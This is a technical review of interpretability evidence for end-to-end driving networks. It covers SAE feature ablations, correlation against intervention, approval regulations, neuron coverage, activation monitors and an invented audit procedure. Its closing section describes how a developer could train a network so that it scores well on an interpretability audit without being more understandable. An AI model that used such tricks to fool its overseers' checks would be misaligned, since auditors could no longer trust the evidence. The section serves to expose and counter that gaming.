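$$I=\frac{|\hat y^{-}-\hat y^{0}|+|\hat y^{+}-\hat y^{0}|+|\hat y^{+}-\hat y^{-}|}{3}$$

The second step gives this method an advantage over changing hidden neurons, because a person can judge whether the decoded image still resembles a road.

The impact score equals two-thirds of the range of the three predictions, because the pairwise distances between three numbers always add up to twice the distance from the smallest to the largest. The score does not show whether raising the variable steers the car left or right, or whether both shifts steer it the same way.

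In the 10% of images with the largest steering errors, impact scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5, and the second variable's score varied most. In the 10% with the smallest errors, the scores were between 0 and 0.5. Bairouk and colleagues suggest that the second variable could reflect critical features such as moving obstacles.

The size of the shift is another possible explanation. $\sigma$ differs between images, so an image that the encoder compresses less precisely receives larger shifts and gets higher impact scores, even if the NCP is no more sensitive. The method may also understate the impact of the most useful variables, because a variational autoencoder usually learns a small $\sigma$ for variables that carry much information about the image and a $\sigma$ near 1 for those that carry little. If an informative variable has a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset and a $\sigma$ of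 0.1, the method moves it by only 0.2. Shifting every variable by its own standard deviation across the dataset would make the scores easier to compare.

The autoencoder version had an average test error of 4.67, compared with 3.22 for the NCP with convolutional features. The researchers attribute the higher error to their emphasis on interpretability, although the errors varied by almost 4 between the ten parts of the data. They tested only in open loop.

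### Sparse autoencoders

A layer in a larger driving network may have hundreds of neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often intervene on features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of on neurons. The SAE's encoder $E$ turns the layer's activity $x$ into a list of feature activities, and a matrix $D$, called the dictionary, turns the list back into an approximation of $x$. Training adjusts both to minimise the average reconstruction error

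$$\|x-D\,E(x)\|^2$$

In the common top-$k$ version, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest feature activities and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Their activities are (1, 0) in a left bend, (0, 1) at a red light and (0.8, 0.6) behind another car, so each neuron responds to two of the three situations. An SAE with three features and $k=1$ can give each situation its own feature, so that a single "car ahead" feature reconstructs (0.8, 0.6) exactly. With only the other two features, it would have to represent the car ahead as a left bend or a red light.

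This objective does not involve driving, and researchers name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the scenes in which each is most active. Even a small reconstruction error can change the driving when the reconstruction replaces the original activity. Ablating a feature is less artificial than ablating a neuron, because zero is an ordinary value for most features.

### Removing three features from a planner

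In *Driving the Wrong Way*, published in July 2026, Franz Motzkus and Sebastian Bernhard inserted SAEs into GTRS. This planner rates many candidate paths and selects the best, with separate outputs, called heads, for progress, collisions, traffic lights and other criteria. The SAE for the main experiment had 256 features, with 64 active at a time, and stood directly before the heads. The NAVSIM benchmark then rated the selected paths on recorded scenes. Removing three features had these effects:

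| Measure | With SAE | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The original planner, without an SAE, scored 0.524, so 0.028 of the 0.096 improvement only makes up for the loss from inserting the SAE.

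Motzkus and Bernhard chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it and also influenced several heads. They do not state whether they chose the features using the same recordings they used for scoring. If they did, the three features may suit those scenes in particular, and the gain would probably be smaller on other recordings.

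They also do not report the effect of removing three random features. This control matters because the score varies with the choice of SAE. With no features removed, it ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 across their top-$k$ SAEs of different sizes. That range is wider than the reported gain from removing features, and its upper end is above the original planner's score.

The drop in progress may explain some of the gains in safety, since a car that covers less ground during a test of a few seconds has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something. The researchers describe the modified planner as more conservative. They call the result an improvement in closed-loop behaviour, but elsewhere describe NAVSIM as an open-loop benchmark.

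Their analysis of single scenes is more directly relevant to interpreting activity. For each feature, they calculated an attribution, an estimate of how much it contributed to the score of the selected path. Attribution depends on a feature's weight as well as its activity, so a feature with an activity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an activity of 0.2 and a weight of 2 contributes 0.4. In the scene they discuss in detail, the most active features were not those with the largest attributions. A feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the selected path, which went straight on. A plot of activity would have made this feature look important for the decision without showing that it favoured a different one. The researchers do not count how often such differences occur across the dataset.

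Motzkus and Bernhard replaced features with their averages and found that those for a car ahead influenced every head. Feature 58 even influenced the traffic-light score. They think the planner learned this from a coincidence in the recordings, where a car close ahead often means both cars are at a junction or traffic light. An intervention can thus show that a network uses some information, but not that the information is a good reason for the decision. Scenes with a car ahead and no traffic light, or with a red light and no car ahead, would test whether the association leads to mistakes.

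These features influenced the collision heads much more strongly when the candidate path would probably hit the car ahead. A feature that matters mainly in danger can therefore seem unimportant in a test based on normal driving.

### Does natural activity predict the effect of a change?

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, October 2026) compares the natural activity of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with the effects of changing them. The planner it studies receives an image from one front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and a route instruction (straight, left or right). It generates 50 candidate paths for the next five seconds and selects one. The SAE had 384 features, with at most 24 active at once.

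Features that tended to be active in the same scenes formed four groups. By assigning each scene to its most active group, the researchers recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. The instruction is one of the planner's inputs, which makes this accuracy less surprising, since the features could preserve it without having to infer it from the road. The accuracies for the separate instructions (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right) imply that 78–89% of the scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right that often.

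To measure how much the features depended on the image, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through the planner with every combination of three instructions and two motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving at about 6 m/s. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variance in feature activity, compared with 26.1% for the instruction and 24.0% for the motion history. Interactions between the image and the other inputs, where the effect of one depended on another, explained a further 18.5%. These percentages apply only to this artificial mix, in which left turns are as common as driving straight. Still, a feature that seems to respond to the road may partly be responding to the car's own motion.

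The researchers then raised one feature at a time in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. The table gives the best feature for each measure of the planned path. Changes are measured in standard deviations of that measure across the validation recordings.

| Measure | Feature | Largest change | Scenes with a consistent response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 137 | +0.715 | 100% |
| Curvature | 118 | +0.472 | 64% |
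| Lateral displacement | 326 | +0.431 | 95% |

Lateral displacement is how far to the side the planned path ends, and curvature is the average sharpness of the path's bends in either direction. These features are the best of 340, so typical effects are smaller. The strongest setting added roughly two standard deviations to features that were already at their most active, so it may have pushed some of them beyond any value in the recordings.

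In another test, an image-editing program turned green lights red or added stop signs or pedestrians, while the instruction and the motion history stayed the same. The researchers noted which features responded, then raised each one separately in unedited scenes. If a feature becomes more active at a red light because it helps the planner to stop, raising it should increase braking. A feature's response to the edited image and its effect on braking had the same sign in only 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing if both signs were equally common. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, so the response accounts for about 3% of the variance in the effect on braking.

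This result casts doubt on inferring a neuron's function from its correlation with the road. The edited images are a stronger test than a recorded drive because the researchers changed only the image, yet a feature's response was still only weakly related to its effect on the planner. Imperfect edits and noisy measurements may partly explain the weak relationship. Some features may also cause braking only in combination with others, and the same could be true of neurons in a lane-keeping network.

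Gagvani and colleagues also made the comparison closest to the correlation score. For each of 270 features, they calculated the correlation between the feature's activity and each measure of the planned path in unedited scenes, then compared that correlation with the effect of raising the feature.

| Measure | Correlation between natural link and effect | Rank correlation | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
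| Lateral displacement | 0.686 | 0.349 | 59.7% |
| Braking | 0.434 | 0.368 | 56.7% |
| Curvature | −0.289 | −0.025 | 40.3% |

For lateral displacement, natural activity was a useful predictor of the effect, although the lower rank correlation suggests that a few features with large effects account for much of the agreement. For curvature, it did not predict the effect, and the signs disagreed more often than they agreed.

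The researchers attribute the result for curvature to its numerical sensitivity. When a car is barely moving, a tiny sideways change to a very short path produces a large curvature. The lane-keeping studies mostly avoid this problem because their cars keep moving and their curvature has a sign. These studies also correlate neurons rather than SAE features, so their results could be better, but nobody has tested this.

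Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated only in open loop. As with the offset and curvature neurons in the example above, feedback in closed loop could amplify a small effect or compensate for a large one.

A closed-loop version would be a small experiment for a 19-neuron controller. Researchers could hold each neuron at its average in turn, let the network drive, and measure how much the car's lateral offset grows. They could then check whether the neurons with the highest correlations with the road are also the ones that disturb the path most when held constant. A single network would give only 19 data points, so a correlation below about 0.46 between the two measures could easily be chance. The five networks of each type that Farsang and colleagues trained in 2024 would give 95 for each type, although neurons in the same network are not independent.

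## What neuron evidence can add to a check before deployment

An approval authority decides whether one particular set of weights may go on the road, so it does not have to judge a type of network. This makes neuron evidence easier to use in one respect, because if this network has a neuron for lateral offset, it doesn't matter how many similar networks would have one too. It is harder to give the authority the assurance it needs about situations the test drives left out.

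More test driving soon becomes impractical. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles, gives an indicative target of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence from driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a fatality, or more than three years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night.

### What the rules ask for

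UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive within a lane until they signal the driver to take over. It has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The regulation's annexes, which MarkLines reproduces, include guidance on critical traffic scenarios and special requirements for functional and operational safety.

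In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted broader rules for automated driving systems. They consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a Global Technical Regulation that other countries can write into national law. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the text will count as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

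Both instruments centre on a safety case, a structured document of claims, arguments and evidence. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules do not fix the test procedures. The proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the vehicle virtually, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after deployment.

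The EU regulation of 2022 applies to driverless vehicles in predefined areas or on predefined routes, and to automated parking. It is therefore not the rule for an ordinary lane-keeping system, but it spells out in detail what a manufacturer has to document. Its compliance assessment has five parts:

- the traffic scenarios to consider;
- an assessment of the safety concept and an audit of the safety management system;
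- tests of the most relevant scenarios;
- a check on whether the simulations are credible;
- reporting once the vehicles are in service.

The newest addition follows this pattern. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for automated valet parking. In return, it added test scenarios, such as a small object behind a curve on a ramp, and left the approval authority to set the pass and fail criteria.

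Three industry standards help manufacturers build the safety argument. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault, for example when low sun blinds a working camera. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the safety case for vehicles that drive without a human. Under all three, the developer assembles an argument and supporting evidence, which could in principle include neuron evidence. But that evidence would have to support a claim about a hazard, and reporting that the neurons have an average correlation of 0.66 with the road does not make one.

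### Openings in the EU text

The EU regulation's documentation rules list inputs, outputs, units and connections, but not neurons. A unit is the smallest part that the manufacturer would identify, analyse or replace as a single item. Manufacturers don't replace individual neurons, so the whole network presumably counts as one unit or part of one. Still, several provisions raise questions that neuron evidence could help answer.

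One requirement is a list of every sensed variable and a description of how each affects the system's behaviour. A literal list would be useless for a network that receives raw pixels, because the variables that matter are the bend ahead and the car's offset and heading, which the network has to extract from the image. Changing the network's internal estimate of offset and measuring how the steering responds would be a sensible way to describe how that variable affects behaviour.

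The manufacturer must also show how it determined the system's logic during development. An engineer can trace a line of hand-written code to a requirement, but end-to-end training produces nothing that can be traced this way. *Driving the Wrong Way* points out that it also removes the interfaces that let engineers test modules separately. If a neuron reliably encodes the car's offset, engineers regain a little of that interface, because they can measure the error in the network's estimate of offset much as they would for a conventional lane detector.

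Approval authorities already intervene in systems, but at the level of whole units. Under the regulation, they simulate a failure inside a unit by feeding false output signals from it into the rest of the system, then observe the reaction. Changing a neuron's value applies the same procedure at a finer level, although the aim is to learn what the neuron does rather than how the car copes with a broken part.

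Confidentiality need not prevent an authority from examining records of neuron activity. The manufacturer can keep the detailed safety analysis in its own hands, but must make it available for inspection and retain it for ten years after production ends. Activity records could be handled on the same terms. The authority's spot checks are supposed to establish that the safety argument is understandable, logical and actually implemented.

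What an authority would accept in practice is less clear. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft document meant to give guidance on evidence for the new UN rules. The UN working party for automated vehicles was due to receive a refined version in September 2026. A decision about evidence from inside a network seems more likely to appear in the guidance than in the regulations themselves.

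### Neuron coverage

The EU regulation allows an authority to assess test results by setting minimum coverage thresholds "for various metrics". In conventional software, coverage often means the share of the code that the tests have run. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed an equivalent for neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activity exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test image:

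$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{number of neurons with } \max_{\text{tests}} a_i > t}{\text{number of neurons}}$$

DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task, such as steering, and alters an image step by step both to make the networks disagree about it and to activate neurons that have so far been inactive. It uses disagreement in place of a known correct answer, so it misses any error that all the networks share.

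*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) used neuron coverage to choose realistic changes to driving images, such as rain, fog, blur, rotation or different brightness. If a change leaves the road in the same place, the steering should stay roughly the same. The researchers counted an error when the steering on the altered image deviated by more than a set multiple of the network's ordinary squared error. They found many errors in steering networks from a public competition.

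The altered images are useful whether or not neuron coverage is a useful measure. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* and found that test sets optimised for higher coverage revealed fewer defects, contained images that were less natural and led the networks to produce a narrower range of outputs. A manufacturer with a coverage target would therefore have an incentive to collect worse tests.

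Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that pass an activity threshold at least once during testing, is close to meaningless for a 19-neuron controller. One left bend and one right bend might bring it to 100%, even if the car never left the middle of the lane. Counting combinations of active neurons instead makes full coverage too hard to reach. Nineteen neurons that are each either on or off have 524,288 possible combinations, while an hour of driving at 30 frames per second contains only 108,000 frames. Many of the combinations could never occur on a road, so nobody knows what share would be enough.

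### Surprise and activation monitors

Another use of activity records is to ask how much a new situation differs from the training data, as the network represents it. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy*, applied this idea to image classifiers and to two steering networks. The version for steering measures surprise as

$$S(x)=-\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}K\bigl(a(x)-a(x_j)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

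where $a(x)$ is the list of neuron activities for the new image, $a(x_j)$ the list for training image $j$, and $K$ a bell-shaped function that is large when the two lists are similar. An image with many close neighbours in the training data has a low surprise.

Suppose one neuron's activity in training was roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An activity of 0.5 is three standard deviations above the mean, and its surprise is 4.5 higher than that of 0.2. A tester can use such values to pick images that the training data hardly covered, instead of labelling thousands of routine ones.

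Surprise is an imperfect measure of danger. A harmless hairpin may cause high surprise because it is rare, while each frame of a slow drift off a straight road looks ordinary until the car is near the edge. Surprise also depends on what the neurons represent. If the convolutional layers never learned to detect a fallen branch, neuron activity will look ordinary when one is in view.

An activation monitor applies the same idea while the car is driving. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2019), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, designed one for classifiers:

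1. Run the training images through the network and record which neurons in a late layer are on and which are off.
2. Store the patterns that occurred with correct answers, separately for each class.
3. During operation, look up the current pattern under the class that the network has chosen, and raise a warning if it differs from every stored pattern in more than a set number of neurons.

Steering commands have no classes, so a lane-keeping version would have to divide them into ranges, such as sharp left or nearly straight. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2020) store ranges of activity instead of on-off patterns, which suits continuous neurons better. A simple box has one interval per neuron and gives a warning when any neuron's activity leaves its interval. It would miss an impossible combination of individually normal values.

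Whether a monitor is usable depends mostly on how often it raises false alarms, and a rate that looks small per image can be too high in a car. Suppose a monitor checks 19 neurons, and each neuron's interval contains 99.9% of its values in ordinary driving. If the neurons were independent, 1.9% of ordinary frames would trigger a warning, or about 34 a minute at 30 frames per second. In practice the warnings would come in clusters, because successive frames are similar.

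Even one false alarm in 10 hours may be too many. If dangerous lane departures happen once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 90% of them, it will raise 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones in that time. More than 99% of the alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if an alarm only saves the recording for an engineer, but not if it makes the car brake.

A network's internal activity can contain information about its errors, which a monitor needs. Gagvani and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict, from sparse-autoencoder features, how wrong their planner's rating of each candidate path was. Correcting the ratings by the predicted error reduced the error of the selected path by 3.44%, and an equivalent additional network without those features performed less well. The gain is modest and comes from an open-loop test, but the test measured driving error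 rather than unfamiliarity.

Recording nineteen activities at 30 frames per second, with four bytes each, takes only about 8 megabytes an hour. After an incident, an investigator could use the log to see whether the neuron for offset had responded to the drift, which would help to tell a perception error from a control error. Both the EU and the UN rules require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service, and such a log would fit into that monitoring.

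### Outputs that people can read

Companies such as Wayve already run learned end-to-end systems on public streets, as Gagvani and colleagues note. Some engineers in industry study the internals of networks. Nvidia's work on PilotNet is an early example, and *Driving the Wrong Way* has a lead author, Franz Motzkus, at the German supplier AUMOVIO. But Gagvani and colleagues find that driving models are more commonly presented as interpretable because of additional outputs, such as a map of occupied space, predicted movements of other road users, a caption or, in Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, written reasoning.

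A readable output such as "slowing for a pedestrian" is far easier to interpret than a list of neuron activities, and it can immediately expose a perception error. But the steering may not depend on it. A network can give this output when a pedestrian is present, yet brake because the car in front has braked. To find out whether the pedestrian affects the braking, an engineer has to intervene, as with neurons, by removing the pedestrian or changing the internal value and seeing whether the braking changes.

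### An audit of a 19-neuron policy

The following audit is an illustration. The network, the thresholds and the outcomes are invented, and no regulator has laid down such a procedure.

A manufacturer has a 19-neuron NCP whose steering in ordinary driving is close to

$$\kappa_{\text{cmd}}=\kappa_{\text{road}}-0.004\,y-0.13\,\theta$$

where $y$ is again the lateral offset and $\theta$ the heading error. On its development roads, engineers notice that neuron 7 becomes more active when the car is left of the lane centre. The hazard that concerns the auditors is a gradual drift out of the lane, and there are 0.75 m to spare on either side.

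In step 1, before anyone records new drives, the manufacturer writes down the claim that neuron 7 carries the car's lateral offset to the steering, and that the policy relies on it to return to the middle of the lane. The manufacturer also writes down the thresholds for the later steps. The claim passes if it names a neuron, a variable, a direction and an effect, because then the later steps can show whether it is false. "The neurons follow the road" fails because it would be compatible with almost any result, so there would be no point in continuing.

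In the second step, the auditors record drives on 20 roads that do not appear in the training data. They start the car ten times on each road, with random offsets of up to 0.4 m and heading errors of up to 2 degrees. Then they fit neuron 7's activity using offset, heading error and curvature. They require the coefficient on offset to have the predicted sign on at least 18 of the 20 roads, and offset alone to account for at least half of the variance in the neuron's activity.

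A pass means that the relationship extends beyond the development roads. If the signs were random, 18 or more would match the prediction in only about one in 5,000 audits. A fail could mean that neuron 7 was responding to something found only on the development roads, or that several neurons together encode offset. A fail wouldn't show that the car is unsafe, but the manufacturer could no longer use this claim in its safety case.

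The third step is to compare the match with chance. Because the auditors drew the starting positions at random, they can pair the neuron's activity in each run with the offset from another run. They do this 999 times and require the correct pairing to be among the best 10 of the 1,000. A pass makes it unlikely that two slow signals matched by chance. A raw correlation of 0.8 does not overturn a failure at this step, because unrelated runs match about as well.

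In step 4, the auditors intervene on neuron 7. They copy its value from a simulated run on a straight road with the car 0.5 m too far left into a run with the car centred. This should change the steering command from 0 to −0.001 per metre or below, which is at least half of the full correction. They then hold neuron 7 at its average value and let the car drive. The car should still follow bends but no longer return to the middle of the lane. They repeat both tests with each of the other 18 neurons.

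If neuron 7 has the predicted effects, the policy depends on its value. The size and direction of these effects matter, because a neuron chosen at random would have the largest effect of the 19 in 5.3% of audits. If nothing happens, the auditors should remove neurons in pairs to check whether another neuron compensates before concluding that the network doesn't use the information. If the car immediately leaves the road in every bend, either neuron 7 does more than the claim states or the fixed value has put the network into a state that never occurs in driving.

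**Step 5: Separating road, path and command.** The auditors construct four situations in which the road, path and command signals no longer match. The table gives the values at the start of each situation, when the heading error is zero. Curvatures are per metre.

| Situation | Road | Command | Driven path | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, car too far left | 0 | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.5 m |
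| 500 m left bend, car too far left | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 m |
| 100 m left bend, car centred | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| The same bend on ice | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0 |

A neuron that represents offset has the same activity in the first two situations and stays near its average at the start of the other two. If a neuron carries the steering command instead, its activity differs between the first two. That neuron would still have passed the copying test in step 4, because replacing a late stage of the command changes the command. Failing step 5 can therefore show that an earlier pass was misinterpreted.

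On the icy bend, the policy steers more sharply as the car slides outwards and its offset grows. The tyres deliver only 80% of the commanded curvature, so the policy has to command a curvature of 0.0125 to follow the bend, which it does at an offset of about 0.63 m. The intact policy should therefore keep the car just inside its lane. With neuron 7 held at its average, the car should leave the lane after roughly 50 m. If the car also leaves the lane under the intact policy, it has failed a driving test, and neuron 7's role no longer matters for that approval.

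For this, the auditors need a simulator that models slipping tyres. They would also have to show that it agrees with physical tests, as the EU regulation requires of any simulation a manufacturer submits. Some tests must still take place on a real track.

Passing all five steps would let the manufacturer argue specifically that the policy corrects drift on unfamiliar roads and does so through a known part of the network. That argument would not outweigh a single unexplained crash. If a policy drives well but fails the audit, the manufacturer's explanation of why the car stays in its lane was wrong, so the reasonable response is to run more driving tests around the hazard, starting with large offsets.

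Retraining the network may also invalidate the result, because neuron 7 may then have a different function. The engineers would have to look for the offset neuron again, if there still is one. According to a document on AI in vehicles that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, retraining a regulated safety system creates a new version that needs to be validated and assessed again.

### In front of the neurons, and beyond 19 of them

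The audit starts after the convolutional layers, so it doesn't test whether their features are correct. A network could pass every step and still steer the car away from the middle of its lane. Suppose a strip of cleared snow looks like the lane edge and makes the car appear 0.5 m too far left. Neuron 7 would respond to the incorrect features as claimed, and the car would steer right, out of the middle of its lane.

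Auditors can extend the test by keeping the car in the same position and measuring neuron 7's activity as they change the scenery, adding snow, tar seams, shadows or worn markings. If the activity shifts by as much as a 0.5 m offset would cause, they have found a perception error before it causes a crash. This would be one of the better uses of a readable neuron, but it only covers scenery that somebody thought to test, and it does not explain how the convolutional layers came to confuse snow with a lane edge.

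Each step is harder in production networks. Even the small research planner of Gagvani and colleagues has an internal state of 384 numbers at each of four stages, on top of a large image network. Testing all pairs from a single stage would take 73,536 interventions instead of 171, and auditors would probably have to work with sparse-autoencoder features rather than single neurons. Fully explaining a network of that size is not feasible, but auditing one claim about one hazard may be.

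Another option is to build the small controller into a larger system and audit only the controller. Whether this helps depends on how much of the driving the controller decides. If the large network that feeds it already outputs a path, an auditor can learn little about how the car drives from 19 readable neurons that follow that path.

### Training for the score

All of this assumes that nobody trained the network to look good in the audit. The correlation score is particularly easy to raise. A developer could add it to the training objective, so that the optimiser minimises

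$$\text{steering error}+\lambda\,(1-C)$$

where $C$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

The crudest way to raise the score is to use idle neurons. Suppose a policy needs only 10 of its 19 neurons, and these have an average correlation of 0.40 with the road. The other nine could copy the steering command and connect to nothing, so the car would steer exactly as before and crash just as often. If the command follows the road almost perfectly, those nine neurons each have a correlation close to 1, and the score becomes about $(10\times0.40+9\times1)/19=0.68$, which is higher than most of the published scores.

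Removing neurons one at a time would expose this trick, because nine of them would have no effect. A second solution is harder to detect. Take a policy with one neuron for curvature and one for offset:

$$x_1=\kappa,\qquad x_2=y,\qquad \kappa_{\text{cmd}}=x_1-0.004\,x_2$$

If offset is unrelated to the bends, the correlations are 1 and 0 and the score is 0.5. Now replace the two neurons with mixtures:

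$$x_1=\kappa+0.002\,y,\qquad x_2=\kappa-0.002\,y,\qquad \kappa_{\text{cmd}}=1.5\,x_2-0.5\,x_1$$

The command is still $\kappa-0.004\,y$. With the same spread of curvature and offset as in the earlier example (0.005 per metre and 0.1 m), both neurons have a correlation above 0.999 with the road, and the score is almost 1. But the network is harder to understand, because the offset, which used to have its own neuron, now appears only as a tiny difference between two activities that look identical on a plot. Independent noise in the two neurons also affects the command about 1.6 times as strongly as noise in the old curvature neuron did.

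The score used in *Driving the Wrong Way* would not be safe either. It finds the feature with the highest absolute correlation for each variable, such as speed or acceleration, and averages those correlations over the variables. This suits an audit better because a network with one good offset neuron is not penalized for its other neurons. But a network could get a perfect score with just one such neuron per variable, even if those neurons had no effect on its steering.

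An authority can reduce the problem by choosing the roads and some of the claims itself after the manufacturer has frozen the weights. It can also ask for the training objective, which presumably falls under the EU requirement to identify the design methods and tools behind the software. It can also give interventions more weight than correlations. A neuron that copies the steering command without affecting it cannot pass step 4. A developer who trained a network to pass that step would have to make neuron 7 correct the car's offset, at least on roads like those in the audit.
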